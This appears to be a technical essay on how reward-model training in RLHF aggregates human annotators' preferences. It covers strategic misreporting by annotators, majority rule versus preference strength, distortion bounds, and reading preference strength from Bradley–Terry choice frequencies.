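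Annotators would not benefit from lying about which answer they prefer if the chatbot treated each comparison as a separate decision. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find conditions under which ordinary RLHF in effect does this. Everyone's utility must be a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and the mix of questions must be the same in training as in use. The chatbot must also choose between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model implies, instead of always giving the one with the higher reward. The trained chatbot then gives each person the same total utility as one that answered each question by picking an annotator at random and following their choice. An annotator who reverses a choice therefore makes the chatbot more likely to give the answer they like less.

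This result holds only if annotators choose without randomness. Someone who slightly prefers A may sometimes choose B, and could gain influence by always choosing A. The result also fails if the developer trains the chatbot to favour the highest-rated answers more heavily, since small changes in the ranking can then have large effects.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

Forced choices don't prevent exaggeration if the developer converts them into numerical rewards for each person. Some training methods fit a separate reward model to each annotator's choices, estimating how much weight the person gives to different features of an answer. They then pick the behaviour with the highest total reward across annotators. An annotator can't state how strongly they prefer an answer, but they can still exaggerate by making the choices that someone with different weights would make.

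*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two annotators and two answers in which one annotator gains by choosing dishonestly. Suppose the first annotator cares only about humour and the second only about detail. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, and a funny answer scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail. If both annotators are honest, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75. But the first annotator can choose as if they disliked detail as much as they like humour. The balanced answer then appears to be worth 0 to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and the funny answer wins. The first annotator's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

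One dishonest annotator can also ruin the result for everyone else. In an example with eleven annotators, the method caps the total weight each person can put on features. Ten of them value the first answer at almost 0.1 each, or almost 1 in total. The second answer is worth 0.01 to the eleventh annotator and nothing to the others, but it is full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. The eleventh annotator pretends to care only about bullet points, so the method gives bullet points the largest weight it allows. The second answer then appears to be worth slightly more to that annotator than the first is to the other ten combined, so it wins, and the true total value falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The paper proves that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Its proof assumes the method already has enough data to estimate the weights accurately, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't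 help. The dishonest annotator needs to know which irrelevant feature to use for this to work.

The paper proves that, with k annotators, every strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility for some preferences. With a hundred annotators, that limit is 1%.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each annotator values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and every other answer at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule, so the results of Gibbard and Satterthwaite apply. Suppose the rule is a dictatorship, and all the other annotators rank the dictator's second choice first and the dictator's favourite last. The dictator's favourite wins with a total value of about 1, although the second choice has a total value of almost k, the number of annotators. If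 only two fixed answers can win, both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help in the worst case. If every annotator has a different favourite but they all have the same second choice, the random dictator picks an answer worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth almost k. This worst-case bound doesn't predict the typical loss, but it means no strategyproof method can guarantee good results for all possible preferences.

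The paper therefore restricts the problem and accepts approximate honesty. Its method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first finds each annotator's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make their observed choices most probable. It then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well and picks the behaviour with the best worst case across those sets.

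The main assumption is that the chatbot's features can vary independently, so that it can become funnier, for example, without becoming less detailed. If the weights were known exactly, the chatbot would then have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. This amounts to a majority vote by the annotators on each feature. The method is exactly strategyproof in this case, because exaggerating a weight doesn't change which side of zero the median is on, and reversing its sign can only move the median away from the side the annotator prefers.

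When the weights are estimated, errors can change the sign of a median, so an annotator may sometimes gain by lying. The paper's limit on the expected gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. The limit is looser if an annotator's comparisons test some features poorly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also gives up strict strategyproofness as too restrictive. Its method instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting to make its favourite answer appear more often.

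The median paper also concludes that its method approaches the highest average utility as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This requires the median weight to approach the mean weight. The proof assumes that it does if extreme weights are rare enough, but this is false when preferences are lopsided. Suppose sixty people give jokes a weight of +1 and forty give them a weight of −4. The median is +1 and the mean is −1, and the gap remains with a million annotators in the same proportions. The method would add jokes, although leaving them out would give higher average utility. Like a forced choice between two answers, it fails to maximize average utility when a minority cares much more than the majority.

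Developers can also discourage lying by checking answers later, but only where there is a fact to check them against. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who judge which of two AI-written traffic reports is right. Road sensors later reveal the correct report, and the platform gives less weight to drivers who were wrong. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then do best by answering honestly. The platform's total loss, compared with always following the most accurate driver, grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If the platform uses the median instead, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

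## Estimating what is lost when strength is dropped

In the example of the sixty and the forty, the forced choice results in A and loses 100 units of utility, or 1 per person. The votes alone are not enough to calculate this loss. If all hundred people felt equally strongly, the count would still be sixty to forty, but A would be the better choice and no utility would be lost.

Even when we know how much people like one of the options, their votes may not show which option has the higher average utility. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a vote on replacing an existing policy whose average utility the planner knows. Suppose every user values the current version of a chatbot at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 70% vote for a new version. Those 70% must value the new version at between 0.6 and 1, and the other 30% at between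 0 and 0.6. Its average utility could therefore be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.88, so the new version may be better or worse than the current one. Manski proves that this range includes the average utility of the existing policy however people vote.

One way to decide under this uncertainty is to minimize the largest possible mistake. Manski shows that the planner should then adopt the new version if its share of the vote exceeds the current version's average utility. Here 70% is enough, but replacing a version that people already value at 0.8 would take more than 80% of the vote, because the change could lower utility much more than it could raise it.

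### Should a mild majority always win?

Political theorists have argued for decades about whether a majority that hardly cares should overrule a minority that cares a lot. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is tired and badly wants to sit and chat. Some theorists, they write, would find it obvious that he should get his way, even if the other three agree on something else. They quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who considered a bare majority with a slight preference facing a large minority with a very strong one. Dahl concluded of majority rule in 1956 that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

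Henry Mayo, another political scientist they quote, agreed in 1960 that such a result would defy common sense. He thought it would not happen in practice, except perhaps with "alienated or permanent" minorities. But a chatbot's users can include permanent minorities. If the forty belong to a religious community and the joke in A is about their faith, they may lose by sixty to forty on every similar question.

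The legal scholar John Hart Ely, whom Manski quotes, argued in 1977 that elections already reflect intensity, because people who care little are less likely to vote or to persuade others. In our example, B wins if fewer than forty of the sixty bother to answer. This could happen when users volunteer feedback. But a company that pays annotators for each comparison gets an answer from everybody, including those who barely care.

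A common defence of equal votes is that nobody can verify how strongly other people feel. Kendall and Carey doubted that polls asking people how much they agree with something measure intensity in a politically meaningful way. They also rejected the idea that preferences should win just because they are intense.

Equal influence may also matter for its own sake. People who lose a vote know that their opinion counted as much as anyone else's, whereas adding up strengths gives lasting extra power to people who feel strongly about everything. This is a reason to accept some loss of average utility, but a developer who wants equal votes for this reason still needs to know roughly how large that loss is.

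### The average loss in a balanced group

Let v be the amount by which a person prefers A to B, so v is negative if they prefer B. We can calculate the average loss if we assume that each person's v is drawn independently from the same distribution and that this distribution is symmetric around zero, so a preference of any given strength is as likely to be for A as for B.

The natural baseline is a coin toss. Compared with tossing a coin, choosing A gives each person v/2 and choosing B gives them −v/2. A developer who knew every v would add them up and choose A if the total was positive, gaining half the absolute size of the total. With many people, the total approximately follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance n × E(v²), where n is the number of people and E means "the average of". The average absolute size of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so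 the average gain is

½ × √(2/π) × √n × √E(v²)

Majority rule gains less because it can't tell which votes matter most. The winner's lead in votes is the absolute size of a sum of n terms, each +1 or −1, so by the same reasoning it averages √(2/π) × √n. Strength is unrelated to which side a person is on, so each vote in the lead is worth E|v|, the average strength, and the average gain is

½ × √(2/π) × √n × E|v|

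Dividing the second gain by the first gives the share that majority rule achieves:

E|v| / √E(v²)

Goeree and Zhang (2016) prove this result for large electorates in *One Man, One Bid*. The share depends only on how much strength varies from person to person. Squaring gives large values extra weight, so the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top when a few people care far more than the rest.

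| Strength of preference | Average strength | Root of the average squared strength | Share achieved by majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 87% |
| Normal distribution of v | 0.80 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 for nine people in ten, 10 for the tenth | 1.9 | 3.30 | 58% |

These losses are moderate because strong preferences fall on both sides and partly cancel out. If 60% of people had preferences of strength 1 and 40% had preferences of strength 4, spread evenly over both sides, majority rule would achieve 83% of the possible gain. In our example the strengths are the same, but all the strong preferences favour B. Majority rule picks A, which yields 60 units, less than the average of 110 units from a coin toss.

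Smaller groups lose a smaller share. Goeree and Zhang ran an experiment with 250 students in Zurich, who had a preference of strength 10 with probability 75% and of strength 70 otherwise. By the formula, a very large group keeps 69.3%, and exact calculation gives 71.1% for eleven people and 78.0% for three. When the students voted, groups of eleven lost 28% and groups of three lost 22%, almost exactly as predicted. After some practice, the students cast only 0.7% of their votes against their own preference.

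The loss per person shrinks as a balanced group grows, even though the share lost doesn't. In a large balanced group, the two answers have almost the same average utility, so choosing the wrong one does each person little harm. If preferences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss is about 0.008 units per person for a hundred people and 0.0008 for ten thousand. But in our example, the loss is 1 unit per person no matter how many people vote, as long as the proportions stay the same.

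### Long tails and unbalanced groups

Schmitz and Tröger (2006), in *Garbled Elections*, calculate the smallest share that majority rule can achieve if the developer knows each side's average strength and the greatest strength anyone can have. They let the developer require more than half the votes for the side that typically feels less strongly, as with the 80 votes that A needed when B's supporters felt four times as strongly. The loss is largest when most voters are almost indifferent and outvote a few who care enormously.

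If the two sides are equally likely and equally strong on average, the share in large groups can fall to 1/√s, where s is the greatest possible strength divided by the average. That is 71% if the greatest strength is twice the average, and 32% if it is ten times. The earlier formula gives the same answer when one person in s has strength s and the others have almost none, because the average strength is then 1 and the average squared strength is s. If there is no limit on strength, majority rule may be hardly better than a coin toss.

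Majority rule does much better if one answer clearly has a higher expected utility. As long as preference strengths are limited and the developer sets the right threshold, the share of the possible gain that it achieves approaches 100% as the group grows, because the vote almost always identifies the better answer. But Schmitz and Tröger find that without a limit on strength, even a moderate imbalance guarantees little of that gain. If each person has a 55% chance of preferring A and both sides feel equally strongly on average, a large group may achieve only about 10% of it.

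Their results, like the formula, assume that people's preferences are independent. Annotators from the same community may share both an opinion and a reason to feel strongly about it, so their strong preferences will cancel out less often than the formula assumes. The calculation also covers only one question at a time, so it leaves out losses from trading off improvements on different questions.

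### The worst case

Computer scientists often measure the loss with distortion, which requires no assumptions about which preferences are likely. For AI training, Gölz and colleagues define it as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, while a distortion of 3 means that the method may achieve only a third of the best achievable average utility.

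If each person's utilities for the two answers add up to 1, majority rule can have a distortion of 3, meaning that the losing answer has three times the total utility of the winning one. The worst case is a bare majority that only slightly prefers the winning answer and a minority that prefers the other as strongly as possible.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half the people | Just over 0.5 | Just under 0.5 |
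| Just under half the people | 0 | 1 |

A wins with an average utility of about 0.25, although B's is about 0.75. This is the worst possible result on this scale, because at least half the people prefer the winner and each of them values it at 0.5 or more. The winner's average is therefore at least 0.25, and the loser's is at most 0.75. On the same scale, the sixty people in our example could value A at 0.625 and B at 0.375, while the forty value A at 0 and B at 1. B's total utility is then 62.5 and A's is 37.5, a ratio of about 1.7.

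Without such a restriction, the distortion has no limit. Suppose 51 people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49 people value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the majority vote, although its total value is 0.51 and B's is 49, about 96 times as much. Reducing 0.01 to 0.001 makes the ratio ten times larger. The distortion is 1, its minimum, on the scale that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use, where everyone's preference counts as equally strong.

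Unlike the loss in units, distortion also depends on where zero is on the scale. If everyone in our example values the answer they like less at 0, the ratio is 160 to 60, or about 2.7. If everyone values both answers 10 units higher, the ratio falls to 1,160 to 1,060, or about 1.1, although choosing A still loses 100 units. A distortion figure therefore means little unless we know how the utilities were scaled.

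The worst-case loss grows with the number of answers. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when there are m answers and each person's utilities add up to 1, the best rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion that grows in proportion to m². Picking the answer that the most people rank first achieves this. The winner must be the favourite of at least 1/m of the people, and each of them must give it a utility of at least 1/m, so its average utility is at least 1/m². With ten answers, that guarantees an average of only 0.01 on a scale where the maximum is 1.

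Choosing partly by chance helps, but Gölz and colleagues note that the distortion must still grow at least in proportion to √m. Suppose a hundred people rank a hundred answers and form ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. Whatever lottery the rule uses, at least one of these ten favourites has no more than a 10% chance of winning. Its ten supporters may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other ninety people value every answer at about 0.01. The favourite then has an average utility of about 0.109, and every other answer has about 0.009. The lottery's expected utility is at most about 0.019, less than a fifth of the favourite's. This case can't be ruled out from the rankings alone, but Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion stops growing with m if people choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model.

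### What one extra bit buys

Asking people whether their preference is strong or weak adds only one bit of information, but it can greatly improve the worst case for two options. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) represents people and candidates as points in a space, like positions on a political map. The strength of a person's preference is how many times farther they are from the candidate they like less than from the one they prefer. Distortion here is the total distance from people to the winner divided by the smallest possible total, so these figures aren't comparable with those for utilities.

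With two candidates and votes alone, the distortion is again 3. The worst case arises when just over half the people stand almost midway between the two, slightly closer to A, and the rest stand exactly where B is. Suppose each person also says whether the other candidate is at least 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as far away as their favourite. The people in the middle say no and the people at B say yes, so a rule can choose B. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that this threshold is the best one and reduces the distortion to 1.83.

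Some loss remains because the extra bit doesn't distinguish a preference just above the threshold from a far stronger one. Even exact strengths would only reduce the distortion to √2, or about 1.41, because they compare one person's two distances with each other but not with anyone else's.

The opinions of people with weak preferences matter surprisingly little. With a threshold of 2, a rule can guarantee a distortion of 2 without data on which candidate the people below the threshold prefer. A forced choice records everyone's preferred candidate but guarantees only a distortion of 3, which is worse.

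With three or more candidates, Abramowitz and colleagues used the extra bit to reduce the distortion to 3.35, when the best known rule using only rankings had a distortion of 4.236. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that rules using only rankings have since done better, achieving 3, the lowest such rules can reach without randomness. Exact strengths would still be an improvement, because they allow a distortion of 2.

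Abbaszadeh and colleagues let people mark the steps in their ranking where they strongly prefer one option to the next. If marking is voluntary, the worst case stays at 3, because people may leave out every mark. If everyone marks every large gap, rules can sometimes do better, but the improvement is smaller when there are many options. Their lower bound implies that no rule can guarantee better than about 2.95 for ten options when the threshold for a large gap is the one that works best for two.

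Asking for a number can help more. Abbaszadeh and colleagues cite a result that applies when each person's utilities add up to 1. If each person ranks the m options and also states the value of one, the distortion of the best rule falls from the order of m² to the order of m.

All of these improvements depend on honest answers. Abramowitz and colleagues assume honesty partly because people often reveal strong preferences by donating money or spending time campaigning. Ticking a box labelled "strongly" requires no such sacrifice, so the sixty could exaggerate just as they could with scores.

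### Checking strengths with a small pilot

A developer can find out which of these cases applies by asking a small sample of people how strong their preferences are. The respondents should have no reason to exaggerate, so it is better to ask about answers the developer has already accepted or rejected than about ones whose acceptance could depend on the survey.

The most important check is whether the minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If a majority share p of people prefer A, the forced choice gives the wrong answer when B's supporters feel, on average, more than p/(1 − p) times as strongly as A's.

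| Split of the vote | How many times as strongly the minority must feel for the majority's choice to be wrong |
|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 1.04 |
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 |
| 70 to 30 | 2.3 |
| 80 to 20 | 4 |
| 90 to 10 | 9 |

In our example the forty feel four times as strongly, far more than the 1.5 times needed to outweigh the majority. A narrow vote can pick the wrong answer even if the sides differ little in strength, but the loss per person is then small. A forced choice does serious harm when the minority's strength of preference is well above the threshold.

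This condition is less demanding than it may look. Manski cites the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato, who called it "a mild assumption" that majority voting and average utility favour the same option. That requires the median and mean of v to have the same sign, and in our example they don't. The developer can use a pilot to check the assumption for the questions at hand, especially on subjects where a known minority may have more at stake.

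If strengths are similar on both sides and the vote is roughly balanced, the developer can use the pilot to estimate the average loss from E|v|/√E(v²). But a short scale can make the loss look smaller than it is. On a scale from 1 to 5, the estimated loss can never exceed about 25%, even if some people feel a hundred times as strongly as others. NVIDIA's graded comparisons allowed only strengths of 1, 2 and 3, which limited the estimate to about 13%.

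A small sample can also miss the people with the strongest preferences. If one person in ten has a preference of strength 10, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance. If one person in a hundred has a preference of strength 100 and everyone else has a preference of strength 1, majority rule achieves only about 20% of the possible gain. But a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including nobody with a strong preference, in which case the estimated loss would be zero. Developers who suspect that a small group has a lot at stake should survey extra people from that group, then weight the answers by the group's share of the population.

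## Reading strength back from how often a person chooses

If people choose with some randomness, repeated forced choices between the same two answers can show how strong their preferences are. Someone who finds A slightly better than B will sometimes pick B, perhaps because they read less carefully that day, while someone who finds A far better will almost never pick B. The choice frequency is the share of these comparisons in which the person picks A.

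### From random errors to choice frequencies

The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a method of measurement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that the same sample of handwriting seems slightly better or worse to a person each time they look at it. When they compare two samples, they pick whichever seems better at that moment.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same idea. Suppose a person judges A to be worth r_A + e_A and B to be worth r_B + e_B, where r is the answer's lasting value and e is a random error that changes from one occasion to the next. They pick A if

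r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B

The chance of this depends on how the errors are distributed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the Bradley–Terry formula results if each error independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

We can see why by replacing each judged value x with exp(−x), which turns the highest value into the lowest number. With Gumbel errors, these numbers behave like waiting times for an alarm that goes off at random, at an average rate of exp(r). Picking the answer that seems better is then like seeing which of two alarms goes off first. Each alarm's chance of being first is its share of the combined rate:

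P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Some people make larger errors than others. To allow for this, let v be how good an answer is for the person, in units of utility, and replace r with β × v. The number β is the consistency parameter, which says how reliably a difference in value decides the choice. Halving the size of a person's errors doubles their β. If p is the person's choice frequency for A, we can solve the formula for the difference in value:

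v_A − v_B = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds of choosing A are p / (1 − p), and their logarithm is called the log-odds. When β is 1, the difference in value equals the log-odds.

| Difference in value | Choice frequency | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |

In the example of the hundred annotators, each of the sixty who prefer A by 1 unit would choose A 73% of the time, and each of the forty who prefer B by 4 units would choose B 98% of the time. A developer who knew how often each person chose each answer could recover the strengths of these preferences and see that B has the higher average utility.

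The estimated strength of a preference depends partly on the assumed distribution of errors. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a frequency of 98% means a difference 3.9 times as large as a frequency of 73% does. Thurstone used a normal distribution, which makes it 3.4 times as large. At 99.9%, the two models give 6.9 times and 5.0 times. Their estimates are nearly the same for weak preferences but differ substantially for the strongest ones.

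### Why strong preferences take the most comparisons

If a person makes n comparisons, the observed share of choices for A has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in this share changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the variance of the log-odds is approximately

1 / (n × p(1 − p))

The standard error is the square root of this. For a standard error of 0.25, we need n = 16 / (p(1 − p)) comparisons. That is about 81 for a difference of 1, 152 for a difference of 2, 906 for a difference of 4 and 48,000 for a difference of 8.

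Strong preferences are the hardest to measure because the estimate depends on how often a person picks the worse answer, which rarely happens. Someone whose values for the two answers differ by 4 picks the worse one about twice in 100 comparisons. If they pick it once, the estimate is 4.6; if they pick it three times, it is 3.5. There is a 16% chance that they never pick it, which makes the estimate infinite. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the worst-case error has no upper limit unless we assume a limit on how far apart the values can be.

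Measuring a strong preference in steps can take fewer comparisons than measuring it directly. If three intermediate answers divide a difference of 8 into four differences of 2, measuring each step and adding up the results takes about 2,400 comparisons instead of 48,000. This works only if the log-odds add up, and errors build up in long chains. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case squared error grows with the square of the number of answers if people compare every pair, and at least with the cube if they compare each answer only with its neighbours in a chain.

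Even 81 comparisons are too many if they all concern the same pair, because people remember what they chose. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) describes a pilot study in which students who saw the same pair of small gambles again almost always repeated their choice, and their remarks suggested that they were remembering it. Memory pushes frequencies towards 0 or 100%, which makes faint preferences look strong. In the main experiment, each of 17 students made 319 choices and never saw the same pair twice.

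### Borrowing from similar pairs

Datasets for training reward models usually contain only one comparison of each pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from different chatbots. Its 130 chatbots had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on average, which is plenty to estimate a value for each chatbot. In a typical reward-model dataset, N answers appear in only N/2 comparisons, so each answer wins or loses once.

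A reward model therefore has to use information from similar pairs. It represents each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and learns a function that turns embeddings into values. If a thousand comparisons each compare a polite answer with a curt one, the model can treat them almost as repetitions of one comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn the choice probabilities this way if it has enough data and the true values change smoothly with the embedding.

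This method assumes that answers with similar embeddings have similar values. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point may have almost the same embedding, even though one recommends ten times the safe dose. A smooth function will give them nearly the same value unless the data contain many such pairs. The method also assumes that people's errors are equally large for every kind of question.

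Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because the best answer is the same under any rewards that give the same ranking. A correct ranking is enough to choose an answer to one question, but not to compare improvements on different questions or to weigh strong preferences against weak ones.

### When a near-certain choice concerns a trifle

A person can choose one option almost always even when it is barely better than the other. Davidson and Marschak point out that a person will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and always choose $5,000 over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal differences in value, the extra cent would matter as much as the $5,000. Psychologists had long recognised this problem, and their rule was that equally often noticed differences are equal, "unless noticed always or never".

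Whitfill makes the same objection to using the Bradley–Terry model for AI answers. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, but the second difference is much more important.

How often people choose one answer over another depends on how large the difference in value is relative to the errors they make in judging it. A spelling error is easy to see, so people rarely misjudge it, and a small difference in value looks large. Suppose annotators avoid a spelling error 98% of the time and dangerous advice 98% of the time. The log-odds are 3.9 for both, although the dangerous advice is much worse. Leaving out choices that people always make the same way does not solve this, because neither choice is certain. Collecting more comparisons would only measure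 the misleading frequency more precisely.

### When the difference is hard to see

A large difference can also look small because people struggle to judge it. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagined several hundred judges comparing the quality of three samples of handwriting. The spread of their opinions is smallest for A, 50% larger for B, and another 50% larger for C. If B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B, the judges will prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often. Thurstone thought it was probably safe to assume equal spread when people compare weights by lifting them, but not when they compare pieces of English writing.

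*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies this to AI feedback by giving every pair its own β. A comparison can be hard because the answers are close in value, or because the important difference is hidden, as when an answer is fluent but subtly misleading. A 55% choice frequency could come from a value difference of 0.2 with a β of 1, or from a value difference of 4 with a β of 0.05. The standard method assumes one β for all pairs, so it treats a serious but well-hidden flaw as nearly harmless.

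More comparisons can't show which of the two explanations is right. Xing shows that any values that put the answers in the right order can reproduce the frequencies exactly if we choose a suitable β for each pair. To tell the explanations apart, we would need other information, such as evidence of how carefully people examined the answers.

Differences in how hard pairs are to compare can even reverse the ranking. In an example of Xing's, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People find B and C easy to compare but have trouble comparing either with A, so A beats each of them 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The better answer wins most of the time in every pair. But when the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%.

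Economists face the same problem when they use randomness to measure how well people understand a choice. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove that a person can choose less randomly and feel more confident but get lower expected utility. For example, an annotator might learn to notice every small flaw but miss a rare, serious one. Randomness reflects how often people pick the better option, whereas expected utility also depends on how much they lose when they pick the worse one.

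### Careful and careless annotators

People differ in β too, so a careful person's preferences can look stronger than a careless person's when they are actually weaker. Suppose a careful annotator has a β of 2 and prefers A by 1 unit. Their log-odds are 2, so they choose A 88% of the time. A careless annotator with a β of 0.5 prefers B by 2 units. Their log-odds are 1, so they choose B 73% of the time. If the developer assumes that both have a β of 1, the careful annotator appears to care twice as much as the careless one, but they actually care half as much.

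People's consistency varies widely in AI feedback data. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical material. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, 19.9% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings for two wordings of the same request differed by more than 30 points. These are scores rather than forced choices, but someone whose opinion changes this much would also answer many comparisons inconsistently.

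Inconsistency can also be correlated with particular opinions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If a developer treated consistency as a measure of how strongly people care, the stricter annotators would gain influence even if they cared no more than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little of the difference in consistency, so a developer would have to measure consistency directly.

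### The case for frequency

Economists who defend choice frequency as a measure of preference strength treat it as a hypothesis that can fail. *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, published by Gérard Debreu in 1958, gives conditions under which it holds. As Davidson and Marschak describe the result, the main condition is that, for any four options, if a person chooses A over B at least as often as C over D, they must also choose A over C at least as often as B over D. Differences on a scale meet this condition, since A − B ≥ C − D can be rearranged as A − C ≥ B − D.

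If this condition holds, and the frequencies vary continuously enough, we can place the options on a scale where a higher frequency of choosing one option over another always means a larger difference between them. The scale is cardinal, because only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. The proof doesn't assume the logistic formula or any other shape for the errors. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) attribute a similar position to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who held that a utility function can represent differences in preference and still be tied to what people choose.

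Debreu's theorem gives the conditions under which choice frequencies behave like differences on some scale, but it does not show that the scale measures strength of preference. Davidson and Marschak propose also testing whether the frequencies agree with the coin-toss choices that economists use to define strength of preference.

This test would expose the trifle problem. Let A be sound medical advice and B dangerous advice, and let C be an answer with correct spelling and D the same answer with a typo. If a person chooses A over B exactly as often as C over D, they should be equally happy with a coin toss between A and D or one between B and C. But almost anyone would prefer the toss between A and D, where the worst outcome is a typo, to the toss between B and C, which could give them dangerous advice. Frequencies are more believable as a measure of strength when the pairs are about equally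 easy to judge. If β is the same for every pair, it changes only the unit of measurement. Chambers and colleagues also find conditions under which choosing less randomly means a higher expected utility, and some standard models, including the logistic one, satisfy them.

There is modest direct evidence that people choose the same AI answer more consistently when they prefer it more strongly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it "much better", but in only 58.6% of the cases where they had called it "slightly better". There were only 75 repeated judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

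### Repeating pairs

A developer can check whether people waver by repeating some pairs days later, with the earlier choices hidden. If β is 1, someone with a difference of 1 should give the same answer both times in 61% of cases, and someone with a difference of 4 in 96%. If people almost always repeat their choices even when their preference is weak, they either remember their answers or have stable opinions. How often they choose an answer then shows only which one they prefer, and the developer needs another way to measure strength.

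The developer should also swap the positions of the two answers. If a person keeps choosing whichever answer is on the left, a developer who looks only at how often they choose each answer could easily mistake that habit for a preference.

### Testing chains of answers

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, log-odds add up along a chain. Someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time has log-odds of 1 for each pair, so their log-odds for A over C should be 2, which means choosing A 88% of the time. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that they choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B and B over C, which here means at least 73% of the time. Differences in difficulty between pairs will usually break additivity, and often the weaker condition too.

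The exact test needs about 314 comparisons to measure these three log-odds with a standard error of 0.25 each, and it would still miss many discrepancies smaller than about 0.85. To test one person, the developer would have to use groups of similar answers instead of repeating three pairs a hundred times each.

Combining different people's choices makes the test easier to run but harder to interpret. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes an experiment in which people chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKats over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Adding the log-odds for the first two pairs predicts 88% for the third. The gap could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, or because some people always want chocolate, others always want fruit, and most prefer KitKats to M&M's. In this experiment and another that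 Si examined, differences between people were enough to explain the failed predictions well. Xing found similar inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes and attributes them to limited attention, but those votes also come from many people.

The frequencies can pass the test without measuring value. Xing notes that a systematic liking for familiar formats or concise answers can produce log-odds that add up perfectly along every chain. If people would disregard the format after careful thought, those log-odds give the wrong values.

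### Estimating each person's β

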